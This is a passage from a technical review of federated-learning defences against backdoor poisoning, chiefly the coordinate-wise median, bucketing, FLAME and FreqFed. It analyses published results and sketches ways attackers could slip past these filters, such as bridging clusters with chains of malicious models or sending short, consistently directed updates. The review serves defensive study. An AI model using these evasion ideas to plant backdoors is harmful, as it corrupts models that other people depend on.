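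The median removes the backdoor if honest clients leave those weights unchanged, because the server then receives seven zeros and two values of 0.01 for each weight, and the median is 0. Neurotoxin, which relies on such weights, therefore looks like a poor choice against the median. But in a larger network, ordinary training changes many of the weights that a backdoor uses. If the honest values are as scattered as in the second example, the attackers can shift those weights a little in every round.

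The rare class in the third example disappeared for the same reason. If the three clients who returned 1 had been attackers planting a backdoor, the server would have received the same nine numbers, and the median would again have been 0. The median can therefore remove a minority's backdoor, but the same calculation also removes an honest minority's contribution.

The median could even preserve some backdoors. The edge-case attack with planes was weaker when honest clients held correctly labelled pictures of them. But if only a minority of clients hold such pictures, the median may discard their corrections.

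Zhu and colleagues tested the median against several attacks, with pictures of digits and clothing distributed at random among 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Three of the attacks planted backdoors: model replacement, DBA and one they call model poisoning. They list the median as failing against model poisoning but name no failure against the other two. For model replacement, this may be because enlarging the updates gives the attacker no advantage under a median. Uneven data and a malicious majority cannot explain the failure, because the data were iid and well under half of the clients were malicious.

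### Honest clients with different data

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured how much accuracy the median loses when honest clients' data differ. They trained on MNIST with 20 clients, none of them malicious, and made each successive digit rarer than the one before. The median's accuracy fell from 97.7% with iid data to 80.4% with non-iid data, while plain averaging stayed at 98.8%. They explain that the model trained with the median on non-iid data had learned only the two or three most common digits.

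An operator would notice a drop of that size, but could easily miss the loss of a single rare class.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) examines a dataset in which half the examples belong to one class, a quarter to the next and so on. Gradients from the same class resemble one another, so the median follows the largest classes and ignores the rest, however many examples there are. Karimireddy and colleagues add that when the data are iid, computing each gradient from a larger batch fixes this, because every client's batch contains a mixture of classes. Larger batches don't bring the gradients closer together when each client holds different classes.

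*Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which median-based training stops at a weight that doesn't minimize the average loss. Three clients train a single weight, and their losses are lowest at 1, 2 and 10 respectively. The average loss is lowest at 4.33. At a weight of 2, the three gradients are 1, 0 and −8. Their median is 0, so training stops there, although the mean gradient is still −2.33. If the third client were an attacker, stopping near 2 would be right. The paper proves that, in general, median-based training is guaranteed to reduce the true gradient only to about the size of the gap between median and mean, and it gives cases where the gradient gets no smaller than that.

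Attackers can exploit these differences without sending anything abnormal. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues designed, every malicious client copies the update of one honest client. Suppose three of seven honest clients return 1 for some weight and four return 0, so the median is 0. If two attackers copy a client that returned 1, five of the nine values are 1 and the median becomes 1. The server can't filter out the copies, because they are identical to an honest client's update.

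### Repairs and what they cost

In bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues' fix, the server shuffles the updates into small groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. In the third example, the nine clients form four pairs, with one client left over. If the three clients with the rare class land in different groups, three of the five averages are above zero and the median is 0.5. If two of them share a group, the median is 0. The first outcome happens two-thirds of the time, so the median now averages 0.33 across shuffles, the same as the mean.

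The table gives the accuracy of models trained with groups of two. The mimic tests had 25 clients, five of them malicious, and used data in which every digit was equally common.

| Test | Mean | Median | Median with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, iid | 98.8% | 97.7% | 98.3% |
| No attack, non-iid | 98.8% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Mimic attack, iid | 93.2% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| Mimic attack, non-iid | 92.7% | 64.3% | 78.6% |

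Bucketing recovers most of the accuracy lost to uneven data when there is no attack, and about half of it under the mimic attack. The plain mean is ahead in every row, but these tests favour it because no client sends an extreme value. Centred clipping, which limits the length of each update's difference from a reference point and then averages, did better than the median with bucketing. On non-iid data it reached 98.8% accuracy without an attack and 91.5% under the mimic attack. However, Karimireddy and colleagues regard setting the length limit automatically as an open problem.

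With bucketing, one attacker can corrupt the average of a whole group. With nine clients in groups of two, two attackers can affect at most two of the five averages. With groups of three, there are only three averages, and three times out of four the two attackers land in different groups and affect two of them, a majority.

Bucketing also lets through backdoors from a minority of clients. If the three clients who return 1 are attackers, the median without bucketing removes their change every round, but with groups of two it lets through 0.5 in two rounds out of three. Karimireddy and colleagues measured overall accuracy and did not test for this. They describe backdoors that exploit rare data as an open problem.

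Chen and colleagues propose adding random noise to each gradient before the server takes the median. With enough symmetric noise, the median of the noisy values is on average close to the mean of the original ones. In the third example, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 would bring the average result to roughly 0.3. But the result would vary by about 0.4 from round to round, so training would need many more rounds to average out the variation.

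They tested the idea only on signSGD, a related method in which clients vote on whether each weight should go up or down. The result of the vote is the sign of the median. On MNIST, with each client holding images of one or two digits, accuracy was very poor without noise and improved with it. Chen and colleagues warn that the noise may make attacks easier because it spreads out the honest values, which lets attackers move the median further.

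A server could also sort clients into clusters with similar data and take a separate median in each. *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* analyses this approach and sets its limit on attackers for the case where they all join the smallest cluster. If that cluster has ten honest clients, eleven attackers would outnumber them, even if the server has a thousand clients in total.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no rule can remove the difficulty entirely, because in the worst case the server can't tell an attacker from an honest client with unusual data. However long training continues, an error remains that is proportional to the share of attackers and to how much the honest clients' gradients differ. The exception is a model large enough to fit every honest client's data at once. The honest gradients then all approach zero, so an attempt to derail training stands out more as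 training goes on.

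## FLAME: clustering, clipping and noise

The coordinate-wise median treats each weight separately, so it cannot detect that a client's model is unusual as a whole. FLAME compares whole models. The server clusters them and drops those that point away from the majority, clips the remaining updates if they are too long, averages them and adds random noise to the result. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three types of backdoored model and match a step to each. Clustering should catch models that point in an unusual direction, clipping should weaken enlarged updates, and noise should counter poisoned models that resemble honest ones in both direction and length.

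Researchers had already tried clipping and noise without clustering. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that their attack still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in a round. Tighter clipping and stronger noise stopped it, but also greatly reduced main-task accuracy (MA). *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* used a small amount of noise that had proved sufficient in experiments, but it is hard for a server to choose the amount this way without an example of the attack to test.

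Nguyen and colleagues claim that clustering and clipping leave so little of a backdoor that weak noise can remove the rest, and that the server can use a theorem to determine how much noise it needs. Their experiments support the complete rule fairly well, but the theorem is much less convincing.

### One round of FLAME

Let $G$ be the global model at the start of the round and $W_i$ the local model that client $i$ returns. The server then does the following:

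1. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of local models.
2. It runs the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN on these distances, keeps the models in the one cluster that contains more than half of the clients, and drops the others.
3. It measures the length $e_i=\lVert W_i-G\rVert$ of every client's update, including those of the dropped models, and takes the median of these lengths as the clipping bound $S$.
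4. It shrinks every remaining update that is longer than $S$, so that client $i$'s model becomes $G+(W_i-G)\cdot\min(1,\,S/e_i)$.
5. It averages the clipped models with equal weights.
6. It adds a separate random number to each weight of the average, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma=\lambda S$.

The noise factor $\lambda$ is 0.001 for image classification and word prediction, and 0.01 for network traffic. Clients receive the noisy model in the next round.

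### How HDBSCAN finds the majority

Some clustering methods require the number of groups to be set in advance. Auror always makes two, so it discards honest models even when nobody is attacking. An attacker can also get backdoored models past Auror by having some malicious clients return random models. The random models can take up one of the two groups, which leaves the backdoored models in the other group with the honest ones.

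HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters itself. FLAME sets the minimum cluster size to $n/2+1$, so at most one cluster can form, and treats every model outside it as an outlier. If several groups of attackers insert different backdoors, all their models should therefore be outliers, whether or not the models resemble one another.

HDBSCAN first links all the models into a tree with the smallest possible total distance. It then treats each model as its own group and joins groups along the tree's links, from shortest to longest. Any group that reaches the minimum size is a candidate. HDBSCAN scores each candidate by the number of models it contains and the distance at which it formed, and picks the one with the most even density.

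Suppose there are eight clients, so a cluster needs at least five models. A to F are honest, and F has unusual data. X and Y are malicious and are planting the same backdoor. The tree has these links:

| Link | Cosine distance |
|---|---|
| X–Y | 0.005 |
| A–B | 0.010 |
| B–C | 0.012 |
| C–D | 0.015 |
| D–E | 0.020 |
| E–F | 0.060 |
| C–X | 0.200 |

The attackers' models, X and Y, are the closest pair, but a group of two is too small. A to E form the first candidate group at a distance of 0.020. F joins them at 0.060, and X and Y join at 0.200, creating candidate groups of six and eight. The group of five is the most even, so the server keeps A to E and drops F along with the attackers' models.

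A model's distance to a group is its distance to the group's nearest member, so attackers can use a chain of intermediate models to connect a distant malicious model to the group. The cosine distance of 0.200 between C and X is an angle of about 37°. Three more malicious models, spaced evenly between C and X, would divide that angle into four steps of about 9°. The cosine distance across each step would be only 0.013, because cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the angle. All five malicious models would then join A, B and C before D, E or F did, even though the attackers would still be a minority of the eleven clients.

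The minimum cluster size is adjustable. *DOPA* (2025), a study of backdoor attacks by a single client, set it to $n-f$, where $f$ is the number of attackers to tolerate, and used $f=2$. With ten clients, the cluster would need eight models instead of six. FLAME could then reject at most two models per round, which limits the loss of honest models but also means that it cannot reject more than two malicious ones.

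### Whole models or updates

FLAME's algorithm computes the cosine distances between local models, which include the old global model. Nguyen and colleagues write that these distances measure the angles between updates, and that enlarging an update therefore doesn't affect them. But the distances between models can be very different from the distances between updates.

If the global model is (10, 0) and two clients have updates of (0, 1) and (1, 0), the updates are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1. The local models are (10, 1) and (11, 0), and their cosine distance is only 0.005. HDBSCAN can handle small distances because it looks for regions that are dense compared with their surroundings. Measuring distance between local models instead of updates can also rank the clients differently, which is a larger problem.

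When two updates $u$ and $v$ are short compared with $G$, the cosine distance between the local models is approximately

$$\frac{\lVert u_\perp-v_\perp\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert G\rVert^2},$$

where $u_\perp$ and $v_\perp$ are the parts of the updates at right angles to $G$. In the example these parts are (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the formula gives 1/200, or 0.005. The length of an update therefore does affect the distance, contrary to what the paper says.

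Comparing whole models works against an attacker who enlarges an update, but it helps one who sends a short update. Suppose the honest updates have length 1 and are at right angles to the global model $G$ and to one another, much like those Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed. The squared difference between any two of them is 2. A malicious update of length 0.1 in yet another direction has a squared difference of only 1.01 from each honest update, so the filter would treat it as closer to every honest update than those updates are to each other. If the server compared the updates themselves, the cosine distance between any two would be 1. The paper's text and its algorithm therefore describe different filters.

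### Clipping to the median length

Suppose the honest updates in the eight-client example have lengths of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and X and Y both send updates of length 10. The attackers raise the median, and so the bound, from 1.05 to 1.15. They cannot push it beyond the range of the honest lengths while honest clients are the majority.

Clipping shrinks E's update from 1.2 to 1.15 and leaves the other four unchanged. If X had passed the filter, clipping would have cut its update from 10 to 1.15. As one of six models in the average, X would then have moved the global model by 0.19 instead of 1.67.

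The server includes the dropped models in the median because the filter may make mistakes. Honest clients are a majority of all clients, but not necessarily of those the filter keeps. If the server used only the models the filter keeps, malicious clients could sometimes set the bound.

Honest updates get shorter as training goes on, so a fixed bound will be wrong at some point. Nguyen and colleagues compared fixed bounds with the median bound on traffic from household devices. A fixed bound of 0.5 kept the attack success rate (ASR) at zero but also reduced the MA to zero. With a fixed bound of 10, the ASR was 100% once at least 35% of the malicious clients' data carried the backdoor. The median bound kept the ASR at zero and the MA high.

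They also built a crude version of FLAME for CIFAR-10 that split the models into two clusters, clipped at a fixed 1.0 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. It had an ASR of 51.9% and an MA of 60.2%, compared with 0% and 89.9% for FLAME in the same scenario. How each step is carried out therefore matters a good deal.

### Results against known attacks

The table sets FLAME's results beside the undefended ones given earlier and adds two other datasets.

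| Attack and dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, FLAME | MA, no defence | MA, FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale, Reddit | 100% | 0% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| Constrain-and-scale, CIFAR-10 | 81.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| Constrain-and-scale, device traffic | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% |
| DBA, CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 3.2% | 57.4% | 76.2% |
| Edge-case, CIFAR-10 | 42.8% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 56.1% | 0.5% | 68.8% | 65.1% |

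The 4.0% for the edge-case attack is probably ordinary error, since Fereidooni and colleagues measured 4.2% for that kind of attack on a clean model. Their clean baseline for DBA's split trigger was 0.4%, so the 3.2% for DBA could include a small remnant of the backdoor if the two setups are comparable.

Nguyen and colleagues say that MA fell by less than 0.4% in all experiments. This is true of the constrain-and-scale attack, but MA fell by 5.0 points in the edge-case test and by 3.7 in the PGD test. These losses come on top of any damage the attacks had already done to the undefended models.

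In further constrain-and-scale tests, FLAME stopped every backdoor, including 13 types of attack by the Mirai botnet, five trigger sentences and 90 image backdoors that each turn one class into another. An untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 cut the undefended model's MA from 92.2% to 46.7%, but with FLAME the MA was 91.3%.

In some tests, the attackers tried to confuse the filter. In one, 40 of 100 clients were malicious and split as many as eight backdoors among themselves. The ASR was zero, and every model the filter kept came from an honest client. In another, the attackers added noise to their own models to disguise them, but this also failed.

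### What the filter lets through

The FLAME paper uses "true positive rate" to mean the share of rejected models that were poisoned. On CIFAR-10 under the constrain-and-scale attack, this rate was 23.8%, so 76.2% of the rejected models were benign. The "true negative rate", the share of accepted models that were benign, was 86.2%, so 13.8% of the accepted models were poisoned.

The paper does not give the underlying counts, but the percentages would fit 42 rejected models, ten of them poisoned, and 58 accepted models, eight of them poisoned. These counts can only be approximate, because they imply 18 malicious clients among 100 and the stated setup had 20. If they are about right, the filter removed slightly more than half of the poisoned models and lowered the attackers' share from 18% to 14%. Clipping and noise must have neutralized the remaining poisoned models, because the complete rule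 had an ASR of zero.

| Dataset | Poisoned share of rejected models | Honest share of accepted models |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 22.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 86.2% |
| Device traffic | 59.5% | 100% |

The filter accepted no poisoned models on the other two datasets, but on Reddit it rejected 3.5 honest models for every poisoned one. This happens because it keeps only the densest majority, which may be little more than half of the clients, and rejects honest models outside that group. Nguyen and colleagues designed the filter to remove only poisoned models with a high impact, so they accept that others may get through.

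The filter did worst in the test described earlier, in which attackers varied their poisoned data rates to bridge the gap between their models and the honest ones. Only about a third of the models it accepted were honest, which means it kept all 80 poisoned models and about 40 of the 120 honest ones. Filtering therefore raised the attackers' share from 40% of the clients to about 67% of the models in the average.

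The complete rule still cut the ASR from 100% to 0% and raised the MA from 92.0% to 100%, even though roughly two-thirds of the accepted models were poisoned. (On the most uneven CIFAR-10 data, the filter also missed the poisoned models, but the complete rule kept the ASR at zero.) This is the best evidence that clipping and noise contribute to FLAME's defense, though it doesn't show how much each contributes.

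### Noise with and without the other steps

Another experiment with device traffic, in which 40 of the 100 clients were malicious, tried three fixed noise levels.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Noise only: ASR / MA | With clustering: ASR / MA | With clustering and clipping: ASR / MA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

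Noise alone removed the backdoor completely only at the highest noise level, which also reduced main-task accuracy (MA) by nearly half. When combined with clustering, the lowest noise level was enough to remove the backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that clustering and clipping reduce how much noise the server needs to add.

That seems right for clustering, but the table has no row for zero noise. The ASR was already zero at the lowest level tested, so the filter may have removed every poisoned model and made the noise unnecessary. The results also can't show that clipping reduces the noise needed to stop the backdoor, because no backdoor remained for clipping to affect. Clipping clearly protected the MA, which rose from 80.5% to 100% at the lowest noise level.

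In a separate test of the noise factor, raising $\lambda$ lowered both ASR and MA, so noise can weaken a backdoor. But neither this table nor the bridging test includes the comparison that matters most for FLAME, which is clustering and clipping with and without noise.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) comes closer to separating the effects of clipping and noise, though it doesn't use clustering. On Reddit comments, clipping updates to a length of 10 left the ASR at 62% and 60% for two of its backdoors. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.015 lowered these to 57% and 55%. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, noise lowered the ASR from about 43% to 35% at the same clipping bound. The backdoors in these tests mostly survived the combination of clipping and noise.

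Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found clipping the more effective of the two against their attack. They explain that the attack works by moving the model far from the global model, and clipping limits that distance.

### The noise theorem

The theoretical argument for FLAME's noise comes from differential privacy, a standard for publishing results computed from personal data without revealing whether any one record was included. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one element and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

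$$\Pr[M(D_1)\in O]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2)\in O]+\delta .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a tiny $\delta$, changing one element can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. A larger $\varepsilon$ gives a weaker guarantee.

Nguyen and colleagues take one dataset to be clean and the other to contain the backdoor. If training would produce nearly the same model from both, the backdoor can have had little effect. Some evidence supports this when a single party trains the model. *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (2019) trained image classifiers on poisoned data, with clipping and noise applied during training, and the attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. In federated learning, however, the server clips a malicious client's model and adds noise only after the client has finished training it.

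FLAME's main theorem states that the global model is free of backdoors if the server adds Gaussian noise with

$$\sigma=\lambda S,\qquad \lambda=\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}} .$$

The proof treats noise on the global model as the sum of noise on all the local models. The usual formula for Gaussian noise includes the sensitivity, which is the most that changing one element of the data can alter the result. The server can't compute the sensitivity without the clients' data, so Nguyen and colleagues replace it with $S$, hypothesizing that a model's sensitivity rises with the size of its weights.

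Nguyen and colleagues define "free of backdoors" as having enough differential privacy, and their theorem sets no limit on the ASR. The theorem is therefore informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small enough for the privacy guarantee to be meaningful.

FLAME sets $\varepsilon$ to 3,705 for images, 4,191 for word prediction and 395 for network traffic. These values are so large that the guarantee rules out practically nothing. The number $e^{3705}$ has about 1,610 digits, so with that $\varepsilon$ a model could have one chance in $10^{100}$ of appearing when the data are clean and be certain to appear when they are poisoned, without violating the definition.

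The formula for $\lambda$ doesn't hold at these values either. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, state the classical result only for $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, and prove that it cannot extend to large values. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, calculate that for $\delta=0.001$, about what FLAME's settings imply, it fails at any $\varepsilon$ above 7.47. They list twelve earlier papers that made the same mistake, none of which used an $\varepsilon$ above 32.

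Balle and Wang also prove that, for any $\delta$ of practical interest, the noise must be at least $S/\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $S$ is the sensitivity. For $\varepsilon=3705$, this is $0.0116S$, more than eleven times the $0.001S that FLAME adds. Noise of $0.001S$ could satisfy the definition only if $\varepsilon$ were at least 500,000.

$S$ may be too high a value for the sensitivity. If the server averages 50 clipped updates, replacing one moves the average by at most $2S/50=0.04S$, ignoring any effect on the clustering or on $S$ itself. With that sensitivity, FLAME's noise would meet Balle and Wang's condition at $\varepsilon=3705$, but the smallest $\varepsilon$ it could achieve would still be 800. This guarantee covers one client in one round, and it weakens when an attacker controls several clients, and also as training continues. By a formula that Zhao and colleagues derive, 100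 rounds with the same noise give the same protection as one round with a tenth of the noise.

According to a second theorem, models with unusual directions or large weights have a high sensitivity, so removing them should reduce the noise the server must add. Nguyen and colleagues prove this for linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and rely on experiments for neural networks. They acknowledge nobody has proved that differential privacy removes backdoors from deep networks, even when one party does all the training.

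### How large the noise is compared with a backdoor

A rough calculation (not in the paper) shows why the amount of noise is a problem. FLAME's CIFAR-10 model has about 2.7 million weights, and each receives noise with a standard deviation of $0.001S$. The noise vector is therefore about $0.001S\times\sqrt{2{,}700{,}000}\approx1.6S$ long, which is longer than any update the server accepts. But its direction is random, so its typical size along any one direction chosen beforehand is only $0.001S$.

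A backdoor requires moving the model in a particular direction. If five of the 50 accepted models are poisoned and their updates all have length $S$ and point the same way, they move the average that way by $5S/50=0.1S$, which is 100 times the noise in that direction.

The last two columns below come from the same arithmetic.

| Model | Weights | $\lambda$ | Length of noise vector | Noise along one direction |
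|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7 million | 0.001 | $1.6S$ | $0.001S$ |
| Reddit | 20 million | 0.001 | $4.5S$ | $0.001S$ |
| Device traffic | 507,000 | 0.01 | $7.1S$ | $0.01S$ |

The pixel classifier from the section on the median is a linear model, the one case the proof covers. Its backdoor was an update of length 0.1, spread over 100 weights, that let a white patch add 1 to the score for "truck". Suppose $S$ is 0.1 and five of the 50 accepted models contain this change. After averaging, the patch adds 0.1 to the score. The noise on each weight is 0.0001, and over the 100 weights it changes the patch's effect by about 0.001. If honest clients don't change those weights, the backdoor reaches its full strength of 1 after ten rounds, while the accumulated noise is about 0.003. Clipping doesn't help, because the length of the poisoned updates doesn't exceed the bound.

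The figure of $0.1S$ is close to the worst case. If a malicious client also trains on clean data, only part of its update moves the model towards the backdoor, because much of it serves the main task. If that part were 1% of the update's length, the attackers' combined push would be $0.001S$, about the same as the noise. Even then the attackers would gain over time, since their pushes add up across rounds while the random noise partly cancels out.

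The noise may still be useful in a neural network, since its total length is large and it disturbs every layer at once. A backdoor might depend on a more delicate arrangement of weights than the main task does, in which case the noise would break it first. That could explain why ASR fell as $\lambda$ rose, and why FLAME stopped the bridging attack when most of the accepted models were poisoned. But this is a guess, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

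The theorem is useful only as a sensible way to scale the noise. Making the noise proportional to $S$ means it shrinks as the honest updates do, so it doesn't overwhelm the model late in training. The factor $\lambda$ is in effect chosen by experiment. Nguyen and colleagues say the server can determine $\varepsilon$ empirically from the clients' median dataset size and the size of the model, neither of which indicates how strong a backdoor is.

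The experimental results don't depend on the proof. The complete rule reduced the ASR to 4.0% or less against all the backdoor attacks in the main tests, and it withstood one attack designed to defeat its filter. This is good evidence that FLAME works against those attacks at those settings, but it doesn't establish the general guarantee that the paper claims. Based on the calculation above, FLAME may be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps updates short, points them in a consistent direction and takes part in many rounds.

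### The cost of hiding the local models

In the private version of FLAME, each client splits its model into two shares that reveal nothing separately and sends one to each of two servers. The servers run the whole rule jointly, and neither sees a client's model as long as they don't collude. To save time, they replace HDBSCAN with DBSCAN, a simpler method that uses one distance threshold for all clusters. Nguyen and colleagues report that this change reduces accuracy negligibly, and on CIFAR-10 the simpler method caught every poisoned model.

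The computation takes up to about a thousand times as long as the ordinary version. For the Reddit model with 100 clients, one round took the server about six hours. Nguyen and colleagues consider this acceptable because the server already has to wait for phones, which are often offline.

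## FreqFed: clustering on the low frequencies of the weights

FLAME can tolerate its filter missing some poisoned models because it clips the models and adds noise afterwards. FreqFed relies on a filter alone. The server rewrites each client's weights as a sum of low- and high-frequency waves, discards the high-frequency ones, clusters the clients by what remains and averages the models in the largest cluster. In tests by Fereidooni and colleagues, this removed every backdoor that worked without a defence. Their reasons for expecting it to work are less convincing. In particular, rewriting the weights as waves doesn't change the clustering unless the server also discards some of the waves.

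### The discrete cosine transform

FreqFed does the rewriting with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a common tool in signal processing and data compression. It turns a list of $N$ numbers $x_0,\dots,x_{N-1}$ into $N$ coefficients:

$$X_k=c_k\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}x_m\cos\frac{\pi(2m+1)k}{2N},\qquad c_0=\sqrt{\frac1N},\quad c_k=\sqrt{\frac2N}\ \text{ for } k\ge 1 .$$

The coefficient $X_k$ measures how much of wave $k$ the list contains. Wave 0 is constant, wave 1 falls once from high to low, and the later waves rise and fall faster. With four numbers there are four waves:

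| Wave | Its values | Coefficient for (4, 3, 2, 1) | Coefficient for (4, 1, 3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653 | 2.23 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.500, −0.500, −0.500, 0.500 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.271, −0.653, 0.653, −0.271 | 0.16 | 1.85 |

A wave's coefficient is the sum of the list's entries, each multiplied by the wave's value at the same position. For (4, 3, 2, 1) and wave 1, this gives 4 × 0.653 + 3 × 0.271 − 2 × 0.271 − 1 × 0.653 = 2.23. Multiplying each wave by its coefficient and adding the results gives the original list exactly.

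The squares of the original numbers add up to 30, and so do the squares of the coefficients. This total is the list's energy. The steadily falling list has 99.9% of its energy in waves 0 and 1, while the other list, which contains the same numbers in a different order, has 85% there.

For a matrix, the transform runs along every row and then down every column. The coefficient in row $i$ and column $j$ of the result belongs to a pattern with vertical frequency $i$ and horizontal frequency $j$, so the lowest frequencies are in the top left corner.

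### One round of FreqFed

After the clients have trained, the server does the following:

1. It applies the DCT to each local model $W_i$, which gives a square matrix of coefficients $V_i$.
2. It keeps the coefficients in the top left triangle, where $i+j\le\lfloor |V|/2\rfloor$ and $|V|$ is the side of the matrix, and lists them in a vector $F_i$.
3. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of these vectors.
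4. It runs HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that FLAME also uses, and picks the largest cluster.
5. It averages the local models of the clients in that cluster, with equal weights.

The last step uses the original models with all their frequencies. The server needs the shortened vectors only to decide which clients to keep.

The triangle contains about an eighth of the coefficients in a large matrix. The share is higher in a small one, with 15 of the 64 coefficients in an 8 × 8 matrix. The CIFAR-10 model has about 2.7 million weights, which would fill a square matrix with a side of about 1,640, and the server would keep about 337,000 coefficients. This reduces the work of computing the distances to about an eighth.

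Fereidooni and colleagues don't explain how they arrange a network's layers in a square matrix. Three of them also worked on the later defence in *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025), which puts all the weights it checks into a single square matrix. FreqFed may do the same.

FreqFed also differs from FLAME by accepting the largest cluster, whatever its size, while FLAME accepts only a cluster that contains more than half of the clients. Suppose six of ten clients are honest and their models fall into two clusters of three. Four attackers who return nearly identical models would then form the largest cluster, and the server would average only their models.

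### The two premises

Fereidooni and colleagues expect a backdoor to show up in the low frequencies because most of the energy in a network's weights lies there and because networks learn low frequencies before high ones. They suggest that a backdoor, an artificial pattern that unpoisoned data would not produce, shifts energy between frequencies in a way the server can detect.

The first premise rests on earlier work, including a paper on compressing convolutional networks, which process images with small grids of weights. Neighbouring weights in such a grid multiply neighbouring pixels, so it makes sense that they often have similar values. This reasoning doesn't extend to the rest of a network, where neighbouring weights may be unrelated. Fereidooni and colleagues do not report how much of the energy in their own models lies in the triangle they keep.

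FreqFed, like FLAME, compares whole local models. The DCT of a local model is the DCT of the old global model, which every client started from, plus the DCT of the client's update. Only the update differs between clients. Even if most of a local model's energy lies in the low frequencies, as FreqFed assumes, that energy comes mainly from the global model. The clustering depends on how much of the difference between clients lies in the low frequencies, which the assumption doesn't cover.

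The second premise concerns a different kind of frequency. Researchers have found that a network fits slow trends in its data before fine detail. If the target is a slow wave with a fast ripple on top, the network learns the slow wave first. Frequency in this sense is how quickly the network's output changes as its input changes, whereas in FreqFed it is how quickly the weights change from one position in a matrix to the next. A network can compute a smooth function even if its weights change sharply between positions.

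*ProtegoFed* (2026), a defence for language models trained on partly poisoned data, cites a finding that makes the second premise more relevant to backdoors: the relation between a trigger and its target output tends to be low-frequency, so networks learn it quickly. This seems plausible, because "if the patch is there, answer ship" is a simpler rule than telling ships from planes. But this is again the frequency of the function, not of the weights. The finding could explain why backdoors are easy to plant, but not why they should appear in one corner of a transformed weight matrix.

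Sheybani and colleagues also argue that the backdoor's target label contradicts what the model has already learned, so the model has to undo some of its earlier training. They expect this to change the low frequencies further. The contradiction could well require larger changes to the weights, but it's less clear why those changes should be in the low frequencies in particular.

### Why the transform alone changes nothing

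The DCT with the factors given above is orthonormal. This means that the waves all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Applying it amounts to turning the whole space, so lengths and angles stay the same. If the matrix $C$ contains the waves as its rows, then $C^{\mathsf T}C$ is the identity matrix, and for any two clients' weights $a$ and $b$

$$(Ca)\cdot(Cb)=a^{\mathsf T}C^{\mathsf T}C\,b=a\cdot b .$$

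The same holds for the two-dimensional version. Cosine distance depends only on such products, so it doesn't change either. If the server kept all the coefficients, HDBSCAN would receive the same distances as from the raw weights and form the same clusters.

Suppose one client returns the weights (4, 3, 2, 1) and another returns (4, 1, 3, 2). Their dot product is 27 and both have a squared length of 30, so their cosine distance is 1 − 27/30 = 0.10. The four coefficients in the table give the same distance, so any advantage over clustering the raw weights has to come from discarding the higher frequencies. If the server keeps only waves 0 and 1, the distance falls to 0.036.

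Huang and Yang (2026), in *TASER*, conclude from the orthogonality of the DCT that FreqFed brings "no significant improvement" over FLAME. Their argument is correct for the transform but ignores that FreqFed then discards the high frequencies. Their experiments did not include FLAME, so they did not test this conclusion.

A rough calculation shows when the cut would help. As in the discussion of FLAME's filter, suppose the honest updates have length 1 and are at right angles to the global model and to one another. The squared distance between any two of them is then 2. If each update's energy is spread evenly over all frequencies, the cut reduces this to an eighth, or 0.25. Now suppose a malicious update also has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, with a share $q$ of its energy in the low frequencies. After the cut, its squared distance from an honest update is $0.125+q$, assuming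 the remaining parts are still at right angles.

| Share $q$ of the malicious update in the low frequencies | Squared difference from an honest update |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.625 |
| 1/8 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.125 |

In the raw weights, the malicious update is as far from the honest updates as they are from each other. Keeping only the low frequencies makes the malicious update stand out if those frequencies hold a larger share of its energy than of the honest updates' energy. If the shares are equal, the malicious update is still as far from the honest ones as they are from each other. If it has no low-frequency part, it ends up closer to every honest update than they are to each other.

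Running FreqFed with and without the low-frequency cut would show whether the cut changes which models it rejects, but Fereidooni and colleagues report no such test. They also don't report how many honest and poisoned models the filter rejected, which Nguyen and colleagues do for FLAME.

In *TrojanDam*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) independently tested FLAME and FreqFed against 14 attacks by a single client on CIFAR-10. FreqFed had the lower ASR in ten, which suggests that the two rules at least behave differently. But its ASR was at least 26.5% in every test. Discarding the high frequencies may not explain the difference, since the two rules also choose their clusters differently and only FLAME adds clipping and noise.

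### The order of the neurons

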